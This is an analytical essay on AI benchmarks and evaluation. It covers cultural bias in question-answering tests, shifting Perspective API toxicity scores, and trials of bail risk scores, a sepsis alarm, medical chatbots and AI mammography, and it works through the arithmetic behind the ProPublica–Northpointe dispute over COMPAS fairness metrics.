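A dataset can also make a dubious question seem worth answering. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) describes research that tried to predict people's sexuality from photographs of their faces. A later audit found that a model trained on such data had learned to recognise stereotypical choices of grooming and style. Another example is a 2020 competition in which programs had to reproduce a ranking of students by IQ scores and school grades, using only short texts the students had written in German. Once a competition has a dataset and a metric, entrants can make measurable progress without considering whether anyone should rank students this way. This is a version of the solutionism trap in which the benchmark supplies the unnecessary problem.

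### Whose world the questions describe

The evidence for cultural imperialism comes mainly from Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*. They chose 30 popular benchmarks, partly by citations and partly by how often developers reported results on them, and read the papers that introduced them. For 20 of the benchmarks, they also analysed the questions. Where a benchmark didn't identify the people and places in its questions, they used software to match the names to entries in Wikidata, a public database. They then looked up each person's gender, occupation and religion, and the location of each place or event.

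- All but one of the 30 benchmarks were entirely in English.
- The United States accounted for 56% of the locations in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 31% of those in StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning.
- Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religious labels in 14 of the 15 benchmarks with enough data.
- In CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, 179 questions contained "he", "man" or "his", while 49 contained "she", "woman", "her" or "hers".

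Some of these imbalances simply come from the source material. BoolQ's questions came from Google searches, and DROP, a reading test with a large gender gap, uses reports of American football games and articles about history. A test of arithmetic with football scores doesn't need to mention as many women as men. The complaint is much stronger against CommonsenseQA, where the writers could have used either pronoun and usually chose the male one, and against any test presented as a measure of knowledge of the world.

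Kraft and colleagues could not find out whether the backgrounds of the people who made the tests explain the imbalance, because benchmark papers disclose so little about them. Human annotators worked on 29 of the benchmarks, but 17 of those papers had no information about who the annotators were, and none gave their age, gender or ethnicity. Researchers at one institution, the Allen Institute for AI, helped write 13 of the 30 papers.

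The study also counted names and pronouns, and did not test whether models gave worse answers about women or about places outside the West. Branford and Kraft argue that they would, because data are expensive and a developer has little reason to buy more about Asia or Africa if the popular tests include few questions about them. That is plausible, but a company that wants customers in India has a reason to improve its model's answers about India whatever the tests contain. Kraft also co-wrote both the study of question-answering benchmarks and a study of toxicity scores that *The Benchmark Trap* relies on, so the three works aren't fully independent.

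### One company's definition of toxicity

Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gives a piece of text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive other people out of the conversation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 140 used it as a measuring tool: 50 to study online discussions, 29 to filter training text for language models and 61 to evaluate language models.

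Jigsaw retrained the model behind the service without giving each version a number that researchers could cite. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models on a safety ranking, which means a developer could have moved up or down the list without changing its model.

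The scores were also uneven across groups and languages. The service gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It wrongly flagged African-American English more often than other English. Outsiders could measure these gaps but couldn't trace their cause, because Jigsaw had not documented who labelled the training data.

Mistakes like these are hard to notice when developers use the same tool at several stages. Suppose the tool wrongly labels a harmless phrase from African-American English as toxic. A developer who filters training text with the tool deletes most sentences that contain the phrase, so the finished model seldom produces it. Removing those sentences makes the model worse at handling the dialect, but it raises the model's score when the developer tests it with the same tool.

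The case gives little reason to single out Jigsaw for blame. The company published its own finding that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, and ran a public competition to reduce the problem. Its tool performed poorly at detecting hate speech in realistic conditions, but academic models did worse. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw disclosed more than its competitors. The case does show that the measurements depend on Jigsaw, which will close the service on 31 December 2026. After that, nobody will be able to repeat them. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but these can't be used to score new text.

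### Injustice without a culprit

Researchers report scores on a famous benchmark because reviewers expect them, and reviewers expect them because a shared test makes papers comparable. Companies advertise their scores because customers look for them, and journalists repeat the scores because they are easy to explain. Each decision is defensible, but together they give the benchmark more authority than anyone decided to give it. Young called harm that arises this way structural injustice, which is why Branford and Kraft don't accuse everyone who uses benchmarks of wrongdoing.

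They still hold some people more responsible than others. The political theorist Maeve McKeown distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice:

- Pure: the harm follows from acceptable actions, and no one intends it.
- Avoidable: powerful people or institutions could change the arrangement but fail to do so, as when rich states leave people homeless.
- Deliberate: powerful people or institutions keep the arrangement going for their own gain, as when multinational companies lobby to keep garment workers' wages low.

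Branford and Kraft place benchmarking in the avoidable category because large companies now know about the problems and can reduce them. FrontierMath and Llama 4 fit this category less well because in both cases identifiable people made a choice that helped their company, so ordinary blame seems appropriate.

Perspective API is a better example of avoidable harm. Hartmann and colleagues argue that Jigsaw could release its models and annotation guidelines at very little cost, or hand the project to another organisation. Meta set a precedent in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, a benchmarking platform, to the non-profit MLCommons.

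### Openness and cost

Anyone can write a benchmark and put it online. Most well-known benchmarks are free, so poorer laboratories can use data that richer institutions have already paid to label, which Koch and colleagues list among the advantages of the system. If the tests are open to all, it is hard to see who is excluded.

Branford and Kraft reply that it is easy to publish a benchmark but hard to get others to treat it as a standard. Koch and colleagues' data support them. In the median research area, 62.5% of the datasets came from within the area, yet datasets borrowed from other areas accounted for 57.8% of use. Researchers were making tests suited to their own problems, but much of the field preferred familiar ones. Gender Shades, the work of two researchers, shows that outsiders can sometimes succeed.

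A more serious objection is that large datasets are expensive, and some require medical records or logs from self-driving cars that few institutions hold. A field also needs some agreement on tests to compare results. Koch and colleagues offer both as legitimate reasons for concentration. If they are right, twelve institutions could dominate without treating anyone unjustly.

Branford and Kraft call the appeal to cost a self-fulfilling prophecy. In their view, progress looks expensive because current benchmarks define it as something only very large models can achieve. If the field gave equal credit to work on neglected languages or close study of harms in one community, a small laboratory could contribute to what the field counts as progress.

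This reply works for the cost of competing, which depends partly on what the tests reward. It works less well for the cost of making tests, since labelling thousands of medical scans takes expert time whatever researchers value. Concentration alone is therefore weak evidence of injustice. The evidence is more convincing when a powerful institution could have done better at little expense. For example, OpenAI and Epoch AI could have announced in one sentence who paid for FrontierMath.

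### High scores and expert ability

Branford and Kraft also cite Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions whose makers wrote that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on such questions. Branford and Kraft recommend scepticism about claims that AI reasons or knows things almost as well as people do, because the companies that promote these claims profit from them.

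They wrote this in August 2026. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November. The proof was found with the company's model Claude and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

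The proof avoids the usual objections to a benchmark score. Claude could not have memorised the answer from a leaked test, because nobody had an answer. The result of checking its steps does not depend on an annotator's opinion or on who submitted it. A company's wish to impress investors is a good reason to demand that its results be checked this way, but not a reason to doubt a result that has passed. Doubt about whether AI can work at an expert level in mathematics is therefore out of date. The proof does not make Humanity's Last Exam or any other benchmark valid, since a capable model can also score well on a bad test.

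Progress in mathematics doesn't affect the claim about who sets the tests either. Ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' data test mathematics, at least in part. The political critics would expect great progress in mathematics if effort follows the tests, although companies have other reasons to want models that are good at it. Even if a model could prove any theorem, its developer could still choose which languages to test, which countries to ask about and whose definition of toxic speech to use.

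## Do test scores predict results once people use a system?

A test score can fail to predict results in two ways. The model may do worse on new cases than on its test set, or it may do equally well but its users may ignore or misread its answers. The framing trap mainly concerns these users, whom researchers have studied in courts, in hospitals and in experiments with members of the public.

A little arithmetic shows what to look for. Suppose a model is right in a share a of cases. Its users keep a right answer with probability k and correct a wrong one with probability c. Then

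share of right final decisions = a × k + (1 − a) × c = c + a × (k − c)

Improving a model's accuracy raises the share of right decisions only in proportion to k − c, where k is the share of the model's right answers that users keep and c is the share of its wrong answers that they correct. If users keep 95% of right answers and correct 20% of wrong ones, raising the model's accuracy from 70% to 90% raises the share of right decisions from 72.5% to 87.5%. If they mostly follow their own judgment, keeping 60% of right answers and correcting 50% of wrong ones, the same improvement raises it only from 57% to 59%. An ordinary test set measures neither k nor c, and both may change as people get used to the model, which is a form of the ripple effect trap.

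### Judges and risk scores

Risk scores for bail look very promising in simulations. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on New York City cases and simulated bail decisions based on its predictions. They estimated that the city could jail up to 42% fewer defendants with no increase in crime.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a pretrial risk score in bail decisions, though they could still depart from it. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied the effects using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but pretrial release rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and crimes by released defendants increased. After allowing for different regional trends, Stevenson found no change in racial gaps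 in detention.

A comparison over time can't fully exclude other causes, and Kentucky used a different score from the New York model. But the New York estimate depended on someone following the predictions, and Kentucky's judges often didn't follow their score. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) conclude that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

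Virginia gives its judges risk scores for sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* found that the scores influenced sentences but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Part of the explanation is that judges also considered blame, which the scores didn't measure. They were lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend but whom courts have long treated as less to blame. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* (2020) found that Virginia judges varied widely in their use of the scores, and a survey showed that judges were divided about risk assessment in sentencing. The average effect may therefore be a poor description of what happened in most courtrooms.

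In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran controlled experiments in which online participants predicted defendants' behaviour, some with an algorithm's advice. Those with the advice still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and participants were poor at judging how accurate their own or the algorithm's predictions were. The advice also led participants to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants, so the way people respond to a score can widen a racial gap.

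A later experiment by Green and Chen, with 2,140 participants, separated predicting risk from deciding what to do about it. Seeing a risk score made participants in a simulated bail court more sensitive to risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In a simulated government loan programme, it made participants more cautious, which reduced aid by 8.3%. Because the score also changed how much weight participants gave to risk compared with other goals, better predictions did not simply produce better decisions.

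These participants weren't judges, faced no defendant or lawyer, and had no responsibility for the result. The experiments show how a score can change a decision, but not how often it does so in court.

### The Wisconsin trial

Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, with real judges in Dane County, Wisconsin. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains that the tool gives each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of new criminal activity. A local table then converts the scores into a colour-coded recommendation, from green for the least restrictive conditions to red for the most restrictive. The scoring is the same everywhere, but the table differs between jurisdictions, so two courts can receive different recommendations for defendants with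 the same scores.

Over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, judges received the assessment in only some cases. They chose between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed the early data and found that the assessment had little overall effect on judges' decisions or defendants' later behaviour. Tentative evidence suggested that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. It had little effect on racial differences.

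If judges barely respond to a score, k and c are almost equal, and a more accurate score would change little. The judges may be ignoring good advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) examined this possibility by comparing judges alone, judges with the assessment, and the assessment alone.

The comparison has to deal with selective labels, since nobody knows how a defendant who received cash bail would have behaved without it. The paper's solution relies on random assignment. For each set of cases,

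needless cash bail = defendants who would behave well on a signature bond − defendants who received one and behaved well

A demand for cash is needless if the defendant would have behaved well on a signature bond. Researchers can't count these demands directly, but they can count the defendants who receive a signature bond and behave well. Random assignment makes the number who would behave well on a signature bond about equal in the cases with and without the assessment, so that number cancels when researchers subtract one set from the other. Suppose each set has 1,000 cases, and 600 defendants receive a signature bond and behave well when judges lack the assessment, compared with 630 when judges have it. The assessment has then prevented about 30 needless demands for cash, though the total number remains unknown.

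In the real trial, the assessment did not make judges' decisions more accurate, and always following it would have produced worse decisions than the judges made. The second comparison gives a range instead of an exact figure because no judge was required to follow the assessment. People can therefore be right to override a model.

The trial covers one county with one local table of recommendations. Cash bail isn't the same as detention, because some defendants can pay. A judge who sees scores in some cases may also apply what they learn to cases without scores, which would make the effect look smaller. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Wisconsin data to simulate several judges and examine how such behaviour could distort the estimated effect.

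*Triage Score* (2026) uses a randomised trial of the same assessment in Utah to develop a score that accounts for what would happen under each possible decision. An ordinary risk score doesn't show when a defendant is likely to miss court whether or not the judge demands cash bail.

### A sepsis alarm that failed on new patients

The Epic sepsis model had problems even before anyone responded to its output. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, offered the model to warn staff when a patient seemed to be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment.

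In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, a test by people who had not built it, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. They measured the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported figures of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alarm threshold they examined, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

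In 2022 Epic revised the model to use a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the model did no better than chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors had recognised a possible case. Some of its apparent accuracy had come from records of what doctors were already doing.

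The validation didn't measure whether alarms changed treatment or saved lives, and one medical centre can't represent every hospital. Defenders of benchmarks can also cite it, because researchers found the problem with an ordinary test on stored records. A hospital that had run the same test before buying the model would have learned a lot without a randomised trial.

### Chatbots and members of the public

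A person who asks a chatbot about symptoms has to decide what to type and which part of the reply to believe. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people manage this in a randomised study led from the University of Oxford. (Andrew Bean was also the first author of the review of 445 benchmarks.)

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three chatbots or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group completed 600 scenarios.

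| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants with chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If chatbot users named a relevant condition in a third of cases, the control group would have done so in about 47%. Participants with chatbots chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group's rate.

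Information was lost in both directions between participants and chatbots. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant began with only part of the relevant information, and in only seven of those 16 did the participant add symptoms later. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, so choosing among the suggestions had helped only slightly. The chatbots' advice was also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

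Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether two benchmarks could have predicted these results. They first gave the models 236 relevant multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a benchmark that uses medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a scenario that fewer than 20% of its users got right.

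Language models playing patients then replaced the human participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. For the course of action, a score ten points higher with simulated patients corresponded to one only two to three points higher with real people. For naming conditions, the two scores were unrelated.

The results also bear on Hardt's argument that model rankings carry over even when scores don't. Command R+ came last of the three models when they named conditions on their own, but first when people conversed with them. This reversal may be due to chance, since there were only three models and the conversation results had margins of error of about six points. Still, the study offers no evidence that the test ranking carried over to use.

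The finding may not apply more widely. The participants were only imagining symptoms, and the scenarios covered common conditions. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, with models that are now more than two years old. Bean, Payne and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether their users would benefit. A chatbot that asked better questions could draw out symptoms that people forget to mention, but people would still have to recognise the right advice.

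Professionals have trouble using good advice too. Bean, Payne and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, although the AI alone did better than the radiologists in both cases. In another, doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

### Breast screening in Sweden

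The best evidence that an accurate model can improve results comes from a randomised trial by Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each scan. The trial used AI to decide whether each scan needed one reader or two and to help radiologists detect cancer, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

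The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a clear scan. The medical reference service epocrates reports the trial's recall, which doctors call sensitivity, and its specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the interval cancer rates.

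| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In a mammography trial, radiologists with AI found a larger share of cancers with less work and without wrongly recalling more healthy women. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that the trial's earlier results showed 44% less screen reading and 29% more cancers detected.

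The figures for recall and interval cancers imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. But interval cancers fell only from about 93 without AI to 82 with it. With numbers that small, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13, so the trial supports the conclusion that AI was no worse on this outcome, but not that it was better. The next screening might have found many of the extra cancers anyway. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those raises recall without helping the patient. The AI group had fewer invasive and fewer large interval cancers, which is encouraging, but the trial doesn't show that fewer women died.

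The study compared two ways of running a screening programme, so it also did not set out to test whether a benchmark score predicts results. It does show that a system that is good at recognising patterns in images can still perform well when real staff use it with patients. Critics who expect every system to do much worse in use than its score suggests need to explain this result.

### Interactive tests without real patients

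Microsoft's October 2026 study falls between an exam and a trial. It tested a system that coordinates several AI agents like a panel of doctors. Lapid (2026) explains in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* that the system starts without the full case. It decides what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests, and revises its ideas as results arrive. Dominic King, who heads Microsoft's health unit, contrasted this with multiple-choice exams: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

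Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system diagnosed 83% of very hard published cases correctly, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Lapid adds that the system's investigations cost less than the physicians'.

These results leave little doubt that the system can work through a difficult case better than a generalist under the same conditions. The doctors weren't specialists working together, as they often would be on such cases (Fox News, *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test*, 2026). The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the gap there was still 33 points.

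The AI chooses the questions instead of relying on the patient to volunteer the facts, which removes one weakness that the Oxford study exposed. But real patients can forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or refuse a test, and the simulated cases leave this out. The study also compared the AI with doctors, so it can't show what a doctor would do with the system's advice. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft plans to test the system next on patients in emergency waiting rooms at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

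Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already used real cases in part of another study. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on the records of emergency department patients. Real records contain the gaps and irrelevant details that exam questions leave out. But staff had already examined those patients and decided what to write down, so the model did not have to get the information from a distressed patient itself.

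### Why some scores carry over

| | Freedom to depart from the output | Source of the model's information | Agreement on the target | Result in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail scores in Kentucky and Wisconsin | Wide | Court records | Low | Little lasting effect |
| Chatbots in the Oxford study | Complete | Members of the public | High | No better than usual methods, or worse |
| AI help with chest X-rays | Wide | Scans | Fairly high | No improvement |
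| Breast screening in Sweden | Narrow for choosing the number of readers, wide for diagnosis | Scans | High | More cancers found |

The comparison between chest X-rays and breast screening is the most revealing because both involved radiologists and scans. In the X-ray experiment, each radiologist had to decide how much to trust the AI. In Sweden, the screening programme had already made part of that decision by using the software to determine how many people read each scan. Radiologists still made the diagnosis, but the programme could benefit from this sorting even if they never adjusted their judgment in response to the software. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the two studies used different software and looked for different diseases.

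Limiting users' freedom to override a model makes results follow the model's accuracy more closely, which is desirable only if the model is good enough and predicts the right outcome. Judges in Wisconsin made better decisions than they would have by always following the assessment, and a hospital that treated everyone flagged by the Epic model would have treated about seven people without sepsis for each person with it.

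A stable workflow makes test scores more predictive because the test can resemble the job. A screening programme takes the same kind of image of each woman and asks the same question about it, so a collection of old scans is a fair sample of future work. Chatbot users, by contrast, may describe a headache in any words. Even scans can differ from those used in testing. In Thailand, software for detecting eye disease rejected photographs that nurses had taken in ordinary clinics. People can also drift back to their old habits while the official workflow stays the same, as happened in Kentucky.

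Test scores are also more likely to predict results when people agree on what the system should aim for. A biopsy can confirm whether a woman has breast cancer, and almost everyone wants screening to find dangerous cancers early. By contrast, doctors have used competing definitions of sepsis, and judges weigh blame, poverty and public safety alongside the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing. But agreement isn't enough, since the chatbots in the Oxford study didn't help even though the doctors agreed on the right course of action for every scenario.

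Four settings are too few to measure how much each factor contributes, especially when the factors tend to occur together, but they support a cautious prediction. A test score is most likely to predict results in use when the model receives the same kind of input as in the test, has a fixed role in the work, and predicts something its users want to know. A bail model meets the first condition better than a chatbot does, but usually fails the other two.

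### What trial would settle the matter

The buyer of a new system should start with a cheap test on local records that the developer has never seen. This test would have exposed the Epic model's weakness. If the system passes, the buyer should run a randomised trial that compares usual practice with the same work done using the system. The participants should be the people who will use it, with their usual workload and power to overrule it. The researchers should also record what the model would have decided alone, so that they can tell a bad model from good advice that people ignored.

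Researchers should name in advance a main outcome that happens to people, such as needless detention or a late cancer diagnosis. They should randomise whole courtrooms or clinics if staff are likely to apply what they learn in one case to the next, and run the trial long enough to see whether staff return to old habits.

Such trials have to be large. A standard approximation for the number of people in each half of a trial, if it is to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d, is

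n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the average rate of the outcome. Suppose the invented court hopes to raise the share of defendants whom it releases and who return for their hearings from 60% to 63%. It needs about 4,200 defendants in each half, or 8,400 altogether. To detect a change of three points in the gap between two equally large groups, it needs about four times as many, or 34,000, and randomising whole courtrooms would raise both numbers. A single county may never have enough cases to show whether a tool makes its decisions fairer, so several would have to run the trial together.

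A court or hospital can use a trial of one system to decide whether to adopt it, but such a trial can't show whether test scores in general predict results. To find that out, researchers would need to randomly assign users to many models with widely different scores, all in the same workflow, and check whether people with higher-scoring models got better results. The Oxford study did this with three models, which is too few to give a firm answer.

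## Can one definition of fairness serve in every setting?

The invented court would have to choose which gap between the two groups to measure before it could test whether a risk score makes its decisions fairer. In the best-known dispute about fairness metrics, a news organisation and a software company measured different gaps in the same data and reached opposite conclusions.

### ProPublica against Northpointe

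In 2016 ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported that COMPAS, a score courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, was biased against Black defendants. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained scores for 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, and kept the 11,757 whom officials had scored before trial. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth. On COMPAS's scale of 1 to 10, ProPublica counted 5 or more as a flag. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and had two years of information on 7,214 people.

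| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it failed to flag white defendants far more often than Black defendants. ProPublica considered this pattern evidence of bias.

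Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong test. Flagged people reoffended at similar rates in both groups, so a judge could interpret a flag the same way for either group. *Response to ProPublica*, published by Northpointe's successor, Equivant, says that ProPublica's statistics did not account for the groups' different rates of reoffending and led to a false conclusion of racial bias.

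Both sides had calculated their chosen metric correctly. ProPublica's reflects what matters to a defendant, and Northpointe's what matters to a judge.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly required two years of follow-up only for people who did not reoffend, which left too many reoffenders in its data. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the precision. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

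### Why the metrics conflict

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' metrics are linked by simple arithmetic. For any group, let

- p be the base rate, the share of the group who have the outcome
- PPV be the precision, or "positive predictive value"
- TPR be the recall, or "true positive rate"
- FPR be the false positive rate

In a group of N people, Np have the outcome, and the model correctly flags TPR × Np of them. If precision is PPV, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms on average. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false alarms. Dividing that number by the N(1 − p) people who don't have the outcome gives

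FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

In the invented court, 40% of group A and 20% of group B miss their hearings, while precision and recall are 60% in both groups:

- Group A: (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 26.7%
- Group B: (0.2/0.8) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 10%

The whole difference comes from the base rates. No programmer can remove it while keeping precision and recall equal. The court could insist on a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, but then something else has to differ. If group B's figures stay the same, the possibilities for group A include these:

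| Group A | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 60% | 26.7% |
| Match group B on precision and false positives | 60% | 22.5% | 10% |
| Match group B on recall and false positives | 80% | 60% | 10% |

In the second row, the model identifies 45 of the 200 people in group A who miss court, down from 120. The third row requires a model that is better than the original at distinguishing group A defendants who will miss court from those who will attend, and the court may not have the information to build one.

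The same equation shows how much of the COMPAS gap came from base rates. The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, which is the product of 1.63 from the base rates (51% and 39%), 0.85 from precision and 1.38 from recall. The recall factor is above 1 because COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who reoffended and 52% of the white ones. With equal recall, the ratio would have been about 1.4. Northpointe could therefore say that equal precision made some imbalance unavoidable, but not one this large.

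Chouldechova also worked out how a gap in false positive rates affects jail time. If a high-risk flag adds 30 days in jail, the average difference between the groups, among people who won't reoffend, is 30 days multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who won't reoffend would spend about six more days in jail on average than white defendants who won't reoffend.

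### When the conflict disappears

If both groups have the same base rate, equal precision and equal recall guarantee equal false positive rates. The conflict also disappears if the model produces no false positives, because the false positive rate is then zero in every group. A stricter standard also requires unflagged people to have the same risk in both groups. When base rates differ, only a model that makes no mistakes can meet it. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) gives this exception as 100% accuracy.

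Near-perfect accuracy is arguably a realistic goal for some tasks. A photograph of a face usually contains enough information to recognise the person, so more and better pictures can push errors towards zero for everyone. A person's age, schooling and job don't determine their income, so a model that predicts income from them will make some mistakes however much data a developer collects. Ding and colleagues compared income models trained on about 50,000 people surveyed in 1994 and on 1.6 million surveyed in 2018. The gap in recall between white and Black high earners was 11.5 percentage points with the old data and 14.8 with the new. A larger and more varied dataset, the usual remedy for biased face recognition, may therefore do little for a bail model.

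A court can also avoid the conflict by deciding that one of the metrics doesn't matter for its purpose. If a flag leads to jail, a false alarm is a serious harm, and the model's errors could make it unacceptable. If a flag leads to a text-message reminder, the same errors do almost no harm, and the court would care mainly about reaching everyone who needs a reminder.

### What a formula can decide

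This arithmetic cannot determine which metric a court should choose. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Selbst and colleagues would agree. Researchers who accept this still disagree about how useful the formulas are.

Selbst and colleagues argue that a mathematical formula for fairness leaves out procedure, context and the chance to contest a decision, so the American 80% rule can only start an inquiry into a hiring test. What the law counts as fair can depend on the characteristic at issue, such as race or disability, on the area of life, and on whether the decision-maker is a public body or a small firm. They also do not want programmers simply to copy the law, because it often does not reflect what sociologists and psychologists have learned about discrimination.

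Defenders of formulas reply that the equation applies to all yes-or-no decisions, including those of a judge who has never used a computer. A judge who jails 40% of one group and 20% of another has a precision, a recall and a false positive rate, although nobody has calculated them. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove, because outsiders can examine trade-offs that a human decision-maker could leave vague.

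That benefit depends on access to records. ProPublica chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws, and a reporter in a state with weaker laws might have learned nothing.

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel defend statistical reasoning but criticize the standard fairness metrics. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), they argue that requiring equal error rates, or banning the use of group membership, can harm the people these rules should protect. They usually prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and to treat people with similar risks alike. ProPublica's data on gender illustrate their concern. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated high-risk, 47.5% of women reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who read the label the same way for everyone would overestimate the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for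 women, but Broward County didn't use it.

Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton raise a different objection in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), arguing that fairness metrics resemble a naive kind of ideal theory. In political philosophy, ideal theorists describe a perfectly just society and measure how far the real one falls short. In Fazelpour and Lipton's account, a fairness researcher similarly picks an equality that one might expect in a just world, measures the gap and adjusts the model to close it. Non-ideal theorists instead start with existing injustices and ask what caused them, who is responsible and what a proposed remedy would do.

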